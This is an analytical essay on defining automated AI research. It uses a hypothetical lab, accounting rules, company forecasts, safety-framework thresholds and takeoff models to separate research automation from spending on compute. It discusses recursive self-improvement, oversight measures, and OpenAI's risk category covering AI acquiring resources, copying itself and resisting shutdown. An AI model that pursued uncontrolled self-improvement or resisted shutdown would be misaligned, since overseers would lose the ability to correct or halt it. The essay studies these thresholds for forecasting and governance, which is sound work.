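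Suppose a laboratory buys $300 million of chips that will last five years and uses 40% of their capacity for research. Because the chips also have other uses, under ASC 730 the laboratory would report $24 million of R&D cost a year, which is 40% of the $60 million yearly depreciation. Under the OECD's rules it would report 40% of the price, or $120 million, in the first year and nothing afterwards. It could not count the chips toward the US tax credit, because equipment that depreciates does not qualify. Rented computers can qualify, but only if someone else owns and operates them at another site and the laboratory is not the primary user. A laboratory that fills a whole leased data centre would struggle to meet the last condition.

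The same chips can therefore add $24 million, $120 million or nothing to R&D spending in their first year. The figures differ because accountants want to spread costs over the years that benefit from them, statisticians want to record spending when it happens, and Congress wants to reward only certain kinds of research spending. Under all three sets of rules, raising the money to buy the chips is not research.

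### Five tasks at Larkmoor

These rules classify employees and expenses. To judge a claim about automation, we need to classify tasks, whether people or AI systems perform them. Suppose Larkmoor has 100,000 chips and has to get through the following tasks:

- **Choosing experiments.** AI systems propose 2,000 experiments a day, but there are only enough chips to run 200.
- **Dividing compute.** Larkmoor gives 60,000 chips to research and 40,000 to serving customers, and it could change the split.
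- **Setting the budget.** The company decides how much to spend next year on chips, sales and everything else.
- **Pitching.** Larkmoor asks investors for $10 billion.
- **Funding.** A pension fund decides whether to contribute $1 billion of it.

Four tests can help to sort these tasks. None is decisive alone, and each fails in a different way.

### Whether the task produces new knowledge

This test is the closest to the official definition of R&D. The work needed to choose experiments well produces knowledge about AI, although the choice itself does not. That work includes small trial runs, studying earlier results and predicting which ideas will still work at a larger scale. Denain and Wu found that most R&D compute goes to exploration, which suggests that much of the research is working out what deserves a large run.

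Dividing compute produces a schedule, and budgeting produces spending limits. Investors may learn something from a pitch, but the laboratory learns nothing new about AI from it. The pension fund may learn a lot about Larkmoor before it invests, but that is knowledge about a company. Investors can do R&D of their own, and the OECD's examples from banking include new risk models for credit policy. If the pension fund invented a better way to predict the returns on AI chips, it would be doing R&D in finance rather than in AI.

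The OECD treats a pilot plant as R&D as long as its main purpose is to gather experience and data, even if the company sells what the plant makes. Once the plant switches to normal commercial production, it no longer counts as R&D. By analogy, chips count as research equipment when they serve an experimental model to a few thousand users so that researchers can study how it behaves, but not when they serve the finished chatbot.

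The knowledge test is too strict on its own. Restarting a crashed training run produces no knowledge, but a laboratory that regularly needs people to do this has not fully automated its research. US tax law avoids the problem by also counting work that directly supports research. A task that fails the knowledge test could therefore still be part of R&D if it directly supports the research.

### Whether results change if people do the task

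Suppose people take over one task from AI and everything else stays the same. If the research results change, the task affects the research.

If people took ten minutes to review each of Larkmoor's 2,000 daily proposals, they would need about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. A smaller team would have to skip most of the proposals or keep the AI systems waiting. Either would change the results, as would reviewers who had better taste than the AI and chose better experiments.

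Pitching to investors is harder to classify. If a human chief executive can raise $10 billion and an AI system only $5 billion, Larkmoor gets more chips with the human in charge, and its research results change. But they would also change if the local power company cut its prices, so a test that counts everything affecting research results as AI research would include electricity pricing and is no use for drawing a boundary.

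The test works better if we assume Larkmoor ends up with the same chips and money whoever does the task. Then it doesn't matter who gave the pitch, who wrote the budget or who at the pension fund approved the investment, because $10 billion buys the same chips either way. Who chooses the experiments still matters, because people and AI could use the same resources to run different experiments.

Dividing compute between research and customers is an intermediate case because the timing of the split can matter. Suppose AI systems give research 90,000 chips during the twelve hours when most customers are asleep and 30,000 during the other twelve. People who meet once a month to set the split would probably give research the average, 60,000 chips, all day. Whether this difference affects the results depends on whether the experiments can use chips that are available for only part of the day.

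### Whether improvement continues on a frozen budget

In this test, Larkmoor stops doing the task but keeps as many chips, and as much money to run them, as it has today. If its AI keeps improving at about the same pace, the task was not contributing to the improvement.

This is close to how Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration. Their baseline model also holds compute fixed, and they add the economic loop as an extension.

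Larkmoor's AI systems could keep improving without any pitches or new investment. If nobody wrote a new budget or revised the division of compute, the old ones would stay in force. Choosing experiments affects that improvement more directly. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 daily proposals are good and Larkmoor runs 200. A perfect selector would include all 20, but a random choice would include only about two, so Larkmoor could lose nine-tenths of its useful experiments on the same budget.

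This test freezes the budget, which assumes that someone keeps funding the company. Pitching to investors can look dispensable only because of that assumption. If Anthropic's investors had stopped funding it in 2025, its budget would have collapsed. A company in that position has to keep raising money just to hold its compute steady.

AI can keep improving without accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% since coding agents arrived. If that is right, a laboratory with a fixed budget and staff would keep improving, but its percentage growth rate would fall. A sustained speed-up would then require more chips, more people or a larger productivity gain from each improvement in AI.

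### Whether the decision needs research judgement

Someone who is excellent at finance but knows nothing about how researchers build AI would choose experiments badly. They would do better at dividing compute, because half of that problem is estimating how much customers would pay for another 10,000 chips. They would need help with the other half, which is estimating what researchers would learn from those chips.

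The more closely a budget specifies the research, the stronger the case for treating it as research planning. Setting a single figure for next year's compute takes some research judgement, because someone has to estimate what the next model will need. Giving $3 billion to one training method and nothing to another takes much more. If Larkmoor's human directors approved budgets of the second kind, people would still be choosing the direction of the research, even if AI systems ran every experiment.

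Most investors buy shares and leave the science to the company. But an investor could fund one project on condition that the laboratory follows a particular plan, and would then be helping to direct research. US tax law recognises a related case, in which one company pays another to do research on its behalf. The payer can count 65% of the payment towards its own research credit if the parties agree in advance and the payer has a right to the results and must pay even if the research fails. An ordinary shareholder in Larkmoor gets no right to its research results.

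This test is imperfect because many people outside research also need research judgement, including regulators who examine AI models and good science journalists. Much of the work inside a laboratory, such as checking data for duplicates, needs very little. The test is most useful for finding decisions that people call financial but that determine what the researchers will work on.

### The case for a narrow boundary

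A newspaper may depend on advertising, but selling advertisements isn't journalism. If AI wrote and edited every article while people sold the advertising space, the newspaper would have automated its journalism. Similarly, Larkmoor needs money to do research, but that doesn't necessarily make getting the money part of the research.

The best argument for counting the work of obtaining chips as research and development is that chips, unlike advertising revenue, are used directly to make the product, so whoever obtains them supplies part of the experiment.

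That reply justifies counting the chips as part of the research, but not the fundraising. An experiment runs the same way whether the laboratory paid for its chips from sales, a loan or, as DeepSeek did in its early days, the profits of a trading fund. The OECD's cost rules make the same distinction, counting rent for research machinery as R&D spending but excluding interest on a loan. The narrow side therefore has the better argument about fundraising.

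Its other argument is that a wider boundary has no obvious place to stop. If Larkmoor's pitch is research because it brings in money for chips, then so is the pension fund's decision to invest, and perhaps the work of the savers who pay into the fund. The same would apply to the lenders and guarantors behind Anthropic's TPUs, and to Anthropic's customers, who earn their money elsewhere. Taken far enough, this reasoning would make automating AI R&D mean automating the whole economy.

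A defender of the wider view can answer by counting only the financing work done inside the company. To count as a unit in R&D statistics, an institution has to be able to make decisions about R&D, including what the OECD calls "the allocation of financial resources". This boundary includes Larkmoor's budget and pitch but excludes the pension fund's decision. It leaves some awkward cases, as most useful categories do, but it ends the regress.

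But it also makes the answer depend on who owns the laboratory. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so the executives who decide how much to give it are inside the company, while the investors who decide how much to give Larkmoor are outside. If the pension fund bought Larkmoor outright, the fund's decisions about how much to give it would become AI R&D even if the same people kept making them in the same way, so this boundary is a poor guide to how much research AI does.

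### The case for a wide boundary

The argument for a wider boundary starts with the effect of financing on the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a laboratory could run short of compute for experiments, for running its AI researchers or for training, and note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. If Larkmoor has more good ideas than it can test, another 100,000 chips might speed up progress more than another 100,000 proposals. It seems odd to leave the people who raise money for chips out of a description of how the laboratory improves AI, since they determine how fast that work can go.

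Something outside a job can limit its speed. If a bricklaying robot stands idle all afternoon because a lorry is late, the bricklaying is still automated. For the same reason, I think Larkmoor's research counts as automated even when something outside it slows it down. But a forecast of its speed has to account for those outside delays, just as a forecast of when a house will be finished has to account for late lorries.

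A laboratory also needs money to keep running. Suppose Larkmoor has $12 billion in the bank and spends $1 billion a month. If its income ended tomorrow, its research could continue for a year. "Fully automated" might suggest a system that needs nobody, but Larkmoor would need people to secure more money within that year.

One objection to counting financing work is that "automated" normally describes who does the work. We call a factory automated if machines do all the work on the factory floor, even though it would stop if the owner didn't pay the electricity bill. The case for counting financing is stronger with "autonomous" and "self-sustaining", which describe what a system needs from outside.

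Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify which claim the boundary is for. Whether AI does all of a laboratory's research depends only on who does the research, including choosing the experiments. Whether AI progress will speed up by itself also depends on where any extra compute comes from. Larkmoor could justify the first claim even if its growth still depended on human fundraisers. Conversely, the economic loop can speed up progress at a laboratory where human scientists choose every experiment.

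I would leave pitching and ordinary investment out of AI R&D, and account for them separately in any claim about acceleration. Dividing compute between research and customers is a borderline case, because it determines how much research a laboratory can do but seldom which research it does. A laboratory that says it has automated its R&D should state whether people or AI systems make this decision, since listeners could reasonably assume either.

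### A boundary that includes chip factories but no financing

Boundaries can be wide in one direction and narrow in another. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. One is the software loop, and the other two run through hardware:

- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips.
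- In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which includes building the factories.

The chip production loop includes much work that falls outside the statistical definition of R&D. The OECD excludes building a factory, most of the work of equipping it for production, and manufacturing start-up. But Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill don't name the economic loop as a fourth loop. Of Larkmoor's five tasks, choosing experiments belongs in the software loop, and the other four don't fit anywhere in their classification.

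This omission makes some sense if the aim is to describe which physical steps AI could take over. A chip factory needs labour, materials and energy, and money is a way to persuade people to provide them. If robots did all the work, from mining the raw materials to running the factory, there would be hardly any wages to pay. But somebody would still own the land, the power stations and the robots, and as long as those owners wanted payment, somebody would have to finance the factory.

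The missing loop therefore matters a great deal over the next few years, while nearly all the suppliers of chips, buildings and power expect money in return, and less in a distant economy where AI systems control robots that can build more robots. A forecast can include the whole chip industry and still assume that people will be willing to pay for it.

### The tasks against the tests

The table assumes that Larkmoor has the same chips and money whether people or AI perform a task. In the frozen-budget column, Larkmoor stops the task while someone keeps paying its current bills.

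| Task | Does it produce new knowledge about AI? | Do results change if people do it? | Does AI keep improving if the task stops on a frozen budget? | Does it need research judgement? | Is it AI R&D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which experiment gets chips | Yes, through trial runs and predictions | Yes | Much more slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Dividing compute between research and customers | No | Only through timing | Yes | Partly | Borderline |
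| Setting the company budget | No | No | Yes | Partly, and more if it specifies research projects | Only where it specifies research projects |
| Pitching to investors | No | No | Yes | A little | No |
| An investor's decision to fund | No | No | Yes | A little | No, unless the investor directs the research |

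## Reading a claim that AI research has been automated

If a bakery announces that machines have doubled its output, a sceptic will ask whether it also bought more ovens. Claims about automated AI research need the same kind of reading, and three questions cover most of them:

1. What work does AI do? Writing code is a much smaller achievement than choosing the experiments or training a leading model from start to finish. Some claims also concern work that AI could do but people still do.
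2. What do people supply? Nearly every claim takes chips, electricity and money for granted. Some need only a fixed amount, while others need the supply to keep growing.
3. Is the claim about who does the work or about how fast AI improves? Speed is harder to interpret, because a laboratory can also speed up by buying chips.

### Anthropic's "given enough compute"

One of the more careful claims comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. They write that people at Anthropic are handing more and more AI development to AI. They think that, "given enough compute", this trend leads to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They call this recursive self-improvement and say that Anthropic has not reached it.

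Under this definition, AI does all the research and engineering while somebody else provides the compute. Speed is not part of the definition. Larkmoor, where people do nothing but raise the money, would qualify.

But "enough" could mean very different amounts of compute, depending on whether it has to cover one successor or a long line of them, which may need a growing supply of chips. If each model took three times as much compute as the one before, the fifth successor would need 243 times as much as the original. Better algorithms could reduce that figure. Favaro and Clark don't say how much compute they have in mind.

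Their best example of research by AI has a known cost. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, finding out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. People also supplied the $18,000, which is a small sum for Anthropic, but the successor to a leading model would cost far more.

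AI is still weak at choosing the next step in research. At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models improved on it only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore doesn't yet do all the work the definition requires.

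Favaro and Clark discuss speed later, when they describe a future in which AI builds its own successors. They expect the pace of progress to depend entirely on how much compute is available, or on how fast AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. If they are right, the people who pay for chips would have more influence over the pace once AI took over the research. They also describe how the trend could stall, for instance if a shortage of chips or electricity made investment more expensive for laboratories.

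Conditions like this are easily lost when people repeat a claim. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted Clark's statement that each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement". That sentence doesn't include a condition about compute, so a reader who saw the claim there could reasonably conclude that the process would need no people at all, even to pay for it.

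### Clark's forecast for 2028

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark defines this as an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This definition is about ability, so despite the label "no-human-involved", the forecast could come true while people still did much of the research.

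Clark expects someone to demonstrate the idea on a smaller model within a year or two. Leading models may take longer, partly because they cost so much more. Cost therefore affects the predicted date, although it isn't part of the definition. Suppose that in 2028 an AI system trains a better version of a small model for $50,000, but no laboratory has let one carry out a $500 million training run. People could disagree about whether Clark was right.

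Clark's evidence comes mostly from tests of coding, reproducing published research, writing efficient code for chips and improving existing models. In PostTrainBench, one of these tests, an AI agent further trains a small open model. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. The people who run these tests provide the computers, and none of the tests measures whether AI can raise money or obtain chips. The results can therefore support only a forecast about research done on compute that people supply.

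The forecast also seems to depend on growing investment. Clark argues that AI doesn't need brilliant new ideas to improve itself, because most progress comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An AI system could automate this process and still need someone to pay for the next, larger version.

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark predicted that by the end of 2028 people would probably be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously". The evidence supports a narrow reading of this claim, in which the person who gives the instruction also provides the data centre. Taken literally, the claim could also include the system obtaining its own chips.

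### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI also has a target for 2028, but for a less independent system. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has already built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

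OpenAI says this researcher would work under human supervision. Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI could therefore reach its target while people still approved every large training run, which would not fit Clark's phrase "no-human-involved". OpenAI's and Clark's dates are close together, but they refer to different claims.

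At present, people at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the company's coding agents write. The agents also need help with ordinary work. More than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

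The agents are expensive to run. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top 10% of users each used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but to give every researcher as much inference as the heaviest users, it would have to buy more chips or take some away from customers.

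OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher, counting only researchers who run them, reached a record in August. It points out that its compute has also grown a great deal since 2025. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments even if their tools stay the same, so the record alone doesn't show that AI has sped up research.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". On this view, an automated researcher is largely a new way to turn chips into progress, so forecasting what it will achieve requires forecasting how many chips it will get.

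### Work that AI could do at the same cost

Cunningham and colleagues define automatability separately from self-sustaining acceleration. They call research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at equal cost. People might still do the work because of regulation or because companies are slow to change.

Anthropic's definition and Clark's are both close to automatability, because both concern what an AI system would be able to do, so neither is enough to predict acceleration.

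The definition's equal-cost condition only compares the cost of using AI with the cost of using human researchers. Suppose a laboratory pays its researchers $1 billion a year and AI could do the same work for $900 million. The research would be automatable. If the AI's whole cost is chip rental and rents then rise by half, the AI would cost $1.35 billion and the research would no longer be automatable, even though the AI would be as capable as before. The comparison does not depend on whether the laboratory has $900 million to spend.

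### Thresholds in safety frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks listing abilities that would call for stronger security or other precautions. The three largest American laboratories all include AI R&D in their lists. The thresholds in these frameworks matter more than an executive's forecast because the company has said in advance what it would do on reaching them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to reach its threshold. Either AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or the rate of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic excludes increases from more staff, more compute or general productivity.

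Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, has one level for automating labour and another for speeding up progress. Google reaches the automation level when AI can do all the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level when its use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. Google recommends stronger security for the automation level, reasoning that someone who stole such a model and had "adequate computational resources" could quickly build much more powerful ones.

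OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At that point OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. These thresholds may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

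| Threshold | Labour or speed? | Level | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | Labour | Replaces all research scientists and engineers | Within five times the cost of staff |
| Anthropic, second route | Speed | Doubles the rate of progress | None |
| Google, automation | Labour | Replaces any team improving AI capabilities | Roughly comparable |
| Google, acceleration | Speed | Progress substantially faster than in the past | None |
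| OpenAI, High | Labour | Equals an engineer assisting each researcher | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, first route | Labour, judged by ability | Superhuman research agent | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, second route | Speed | A new generation in a fifth of the time | None |

None of these thresholds requires AI to raise money. OpenAI puts an AI system's ability to "acquire resources" in a separate category, alongside its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It also treats "recursively self improving" and "fully automated AI R&D" as the same thing. An AI system can therefore meet OpenAI's definition of recursive self-improvement while people pay for everything it uses.

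If Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year, AI that could replace them for $5 billion a year would meet the threshold under the company's allowance on cost. Anthropic would need another $4 billion a year to make the switch. The threshold is a sensible warning because AI costs often fall quickly, but reaching it would not mean that the company could afford to automate its research.

The labour thresholds are also hard for outsiders to check. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist and decides for itself whether a model is one. The critique also points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

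### What extra chips do to a speed threshold

Suppose a laboratory's physical compute grows 4-fold in a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, so its effective compute grows 12-fold. The next year, investors provide more money and physical compute grows 8-fold. If efficiency still grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 24-fold. The growth factor has doubled because of the extra investment, with the same people doing the same research.

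Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. By that definition, 24-fold growth in effective compute in a year, instead of the normal 12-fold, does not double the rate of progress. Two years of 12-fold growth would multiply effective compute by 144, so 24-fold growth is worth only about 1.28 years of normal progress.

Anthropic added this definition in April 2026 to clarify the threshold. The earlier wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is easier, since researchers who produce twice as much don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

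| Growth over one year | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 1 |
| More money for chips | 8-fold | 3-fold | 24-fold | 1.28 |
| Double the rate through chips alone | 48-fold | 3-fold | 144-fold | 2 |
| Better AI research but less money | 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 1 |

A laboratory would find it very hard to reach Anthropic's speed threshold just by spending more, even if Anthropic had not excluded extra compute. OpenAI's threshold, five times the normal rate for three months, would be harder still. It requires 15 months of progress, which would multiply effective compute by about 22. If efficiency grew at its normal rate, physical compute would have to grow about 17-fold in those three months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute took two years to grow that much.

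Google's acceleration level is easier to confuse with a spending boom, because it sets no numerical threshold. Progress that is 28% faster might count as "substantially accelerating". Google requires that AI was used to speed up development, but every large laboratory now uses AI in its research, so an evaluator would still have to work out how much of the 28% came from AI and how much from the chips.

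The last row of the table has the opposite problem. AI has doubled the yearly gain in efficiency from 3-fold to 6-fold, but a shortage of money has halved the growth factor for chips, so overall progress looks normal. Someone who watched only the overall speed of progress would not notice the large change in the research until funding recovered.

Excluding extra compute, as Anthropic does, is right in principle but difficult in practice. More chips let researchers test more ideas, which can also raise algorithmic efficiency. Pachocki observes that algorithmic progress tends to accompany access to compute. If an 8-fold rise in chips also lifted the yearly gain in efficiency from 3-fold to 4-fold, a simple calculation would count the extra efficiency as better research, even though it came from buying more chips.

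The exclusion also means that the economic feedback loop doesn't count. If revenue from better products doubled the rate of progress only by paying for more chips, Anthropic would not have reached its threshold. That is reasonable for a test of automation but less so for a warning about speed, because governments would have just as little time to respond to new capabilities.

### Measures that separate spending from automation

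More detailed measurements would help readers assess a claim that AI research has been automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and human oversight. One is the capital share of AI R&D, which is the percentage of all AI R&D spending that goes to compute. A rising share could be a sign that AI is replacing researchers.

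A rising capital share could also result from increased investment. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers, so its capital share is 67%. If investors pay for another $4 billion of compute, the share rises to 80%. If AI instead replaces half the researchers and halves the wage bill, with no change in compute, the share also rises to 80%. A reader therefore can't tell from the capital share alone whether the laboratory has automated half its research jobs or none.

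Chan and colleagues propose other measures that can distinguish the two cases. One is the number of researchers, which would fall in the second case but not in the first. Another is how laboratories divide compute among research activities, because running AI researchers takes more inference. A third is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which leaves out the direct effect of buying chips.

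Two more measures concern decisions. One is a regular survey of how far AI takes part in important choices, such as research priorities and large training runs. The other is a list of the actions AI systems may take without human approval. If companies included spending limits and chip allocation, the list would show whether people still controlled the budget.

Chan and colleagues consider the capital share and the division of compute relatively easy for companies to report. They suggest that governments collect both confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But none of the 14 measures shows where the money comes from. A laboratory could have a capital share of 80% whether its customers or its investors paid for the compute, and only payment by customers would suggest that the economic loop had closed. Companies could fill this gap by reporting how much of their research compute they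 pay for with sales revenue left after other costs.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that Anthropic has published figures on its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development, human oversight and the resources it uses, and that OpenAI has published similar figures. Neither company has proposed a threshold for these measures that would trigger limits on its research.

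### Stating the financing condition

Definitions will matter more if governments write them into law. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards for continued development. If a law covered only research without any human involvement, a company could keep one person to approve chip purchases and argue that the law didn't apply. If it covered any large increase in speed, it could apply to a company that had only bought more chips. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by defining automation in terms of research tasks and dealing with the supply of compute separately.

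A company can do the same in a single sentence. Larkmoor might say, "AI systems choose, run and judge all our experiments and train each new model, using 60,000 chips that people pay for and assign to research, and we don't expect progress to keep speeding up unless those people provide more chips."

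## Finding the spending assumption in a takeoff model

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does much of the work of improving them. The main result is usually a date or a speed, such as ten years of progress in one year. Two modellers who agree about how good AI is at research can still get very different results if one assumes a fixed number of chips and the other assumes the number grows every year. This assumption may be a single line in an appendix or one row of a spreadsheet.

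### The variable that pays for compute

A reader can find the spending assumption by locating the equation or row that gives next year's compute and checking what that value depends on. The symbol for compute could be C, K, Q or T, and some models have separate symbols for training, experiments and inference.

| Next year's compute depends on | Spending assumption |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because compute is constant | Frozen compute |
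| Only the date | A path set in advance |
| What AI can do, or what it earns | A rule that responds to AI's success |
| Whatever gives the best outcome over the whole simulation | The choice of an optimising agent |

It also matters whether a model holds spending or compute constant, because compute can still grow under constant spending as chips get cheaper. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected the full cost of owning computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. At those prices, a company that spent $400 million each year would add 16,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 and nearly 27,000 in 2027.

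"Investors stop" can mean several things. If they stop increasing their spending, the stock of chips keeps growing for a while. If they stop buying chips, the stock stays level and then shrinks as old chips wear out. If they stop paying for rent and electricity, and customers don't pay instead, the research ends.

### Frozen compute

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume no new compute at all in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulate a company whose AI has just taken over all its research. In place of each human researcher, the company has 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Leaving out some constants, their equations combine into one:

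growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β) × C^(λ(1 − α))

S is the level of AI software and C is the compute for experiments. The other symbols describe how research works:

- α is the weight of thinking in research, as opposed to running experiments.
- λ is below one if researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Because C is constant, only S can change the growth rate. Growth accelerates if the gain from extra AI labour, λα, is greater than β. If λα exceeds β by 0.1, each doubling of S takes about 7% less time than the one before, so the eleventh takes half as long as the first.

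Davidson and Houlden think this acceleration has about a 60% chance of happening, at least at first. They also assume that automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and that software can improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before it hits a limit. These guesses give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress does. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of progress without new chips requires six years' worth of software improvement.

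This requires only enough spending to keep the existing chips running. The result holds even if investors refuse to buy more, because Davidson and Houlden assumed no additional chips. If the company loses chips, C falls and progress slows. If λ(1 − α) were 0.3, for example, losing half the chips would slow software progress by about 19%.

That is a mild penalty for losing half the laboratory's equipment, and it comes from the form of the equation. Forethought assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, and flags this assumption as important. If some experiments have no substitute, a million brilliant AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

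Cunningham and colleagues describe a small test of what extra AI labour can achieve, with results published by the evaluation group METR in July 2026. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found savings cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run on a single task, and newer agents may level off later.

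### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

Freezing compute is a good way to isolate the software feedback loop. If progress accelerates without any added chips, revenue from AI products can't be the cause. Davidson and Houlden also call the assumption conservative, since compute will probably keep growing and add to the progress they calculate.

It may be less conservative than it looks. Researchers measured past software progress in years when compute was growing fast, and some of that progress may have depended on the growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. They found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over the older LSTM as scale increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer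 to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher standard, which takes more compute with either design.

Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better ways of adjusting the model during training, helped by a small factor that stayed about the same at every scale. They then extrapolated their results to the compute that notable models used in 2023. At that scale, progress since 2012 comes to a factor of about 3,360, and 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, depends on having a lot of compute. At the scale of their smallest experiments, the same decade of research may have been worth a factor of only about 20.

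The study extrapolates a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, which was tiny by 2023 standards. The total is also sensitive to how well the LSTM could have performed with more careful tuning. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only the initial stage of training, so it leaves out the later techniques behind much recent progress.

Even so, it exposes a problem with measuring software progress. Suppose a laboratory trains the same transformer design every year, each time with more compute, and its researchers discover nothing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its models would seem to gain about 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when compared with an LSTM. The gain disappears if the baseline is an ordinary transformer instead. A modeller who uses 63% as the pace of software research, and then freezes compute, is still counting a gain that came from buying more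 chips.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in an appendix. Let C now stand for AI capabilities, A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so better algorithms always help. The alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only up to the level the available compute can exploit.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
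|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

In the second row, AI researchers have made the algorithms a hundred times better. Capabilities rise a hundredfold under the usual assumption and not at all under the alternative, because they can't exceed T², or 100. In the third row, the laboratory doubles its compute. Under the alternative, capabilities quadruple, since the extra chips also let the laboratory use algorithms it already had.

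Davidson and Houlden's simulation includes a limit on software, but that limit is at least a millionfold improvement away and does not depend on the number of chips. If the limit were instead close and moved only when somebody bought compute, the simulation would stall early. Reality is probably somewhere in between, since some software changes help at every scale.

A good counterargument, which Cunningham and colleagues also make, is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed number of chips, although academic researchers with small budgets do some of this. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed compute would look for those methods. Nobody knows how many exist, so the historical record can't show how far software could improve without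 more compute.

### Spending on a path set in advance

Many forecasters expect compute to keep growing, and the simplest way to model this is to specify how much there will be each year. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 report that estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain. To turn that estimate into a date, Cotra projected how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run, with the amount rising quickly at first and later only as fast as the economy. The report's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive work, was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

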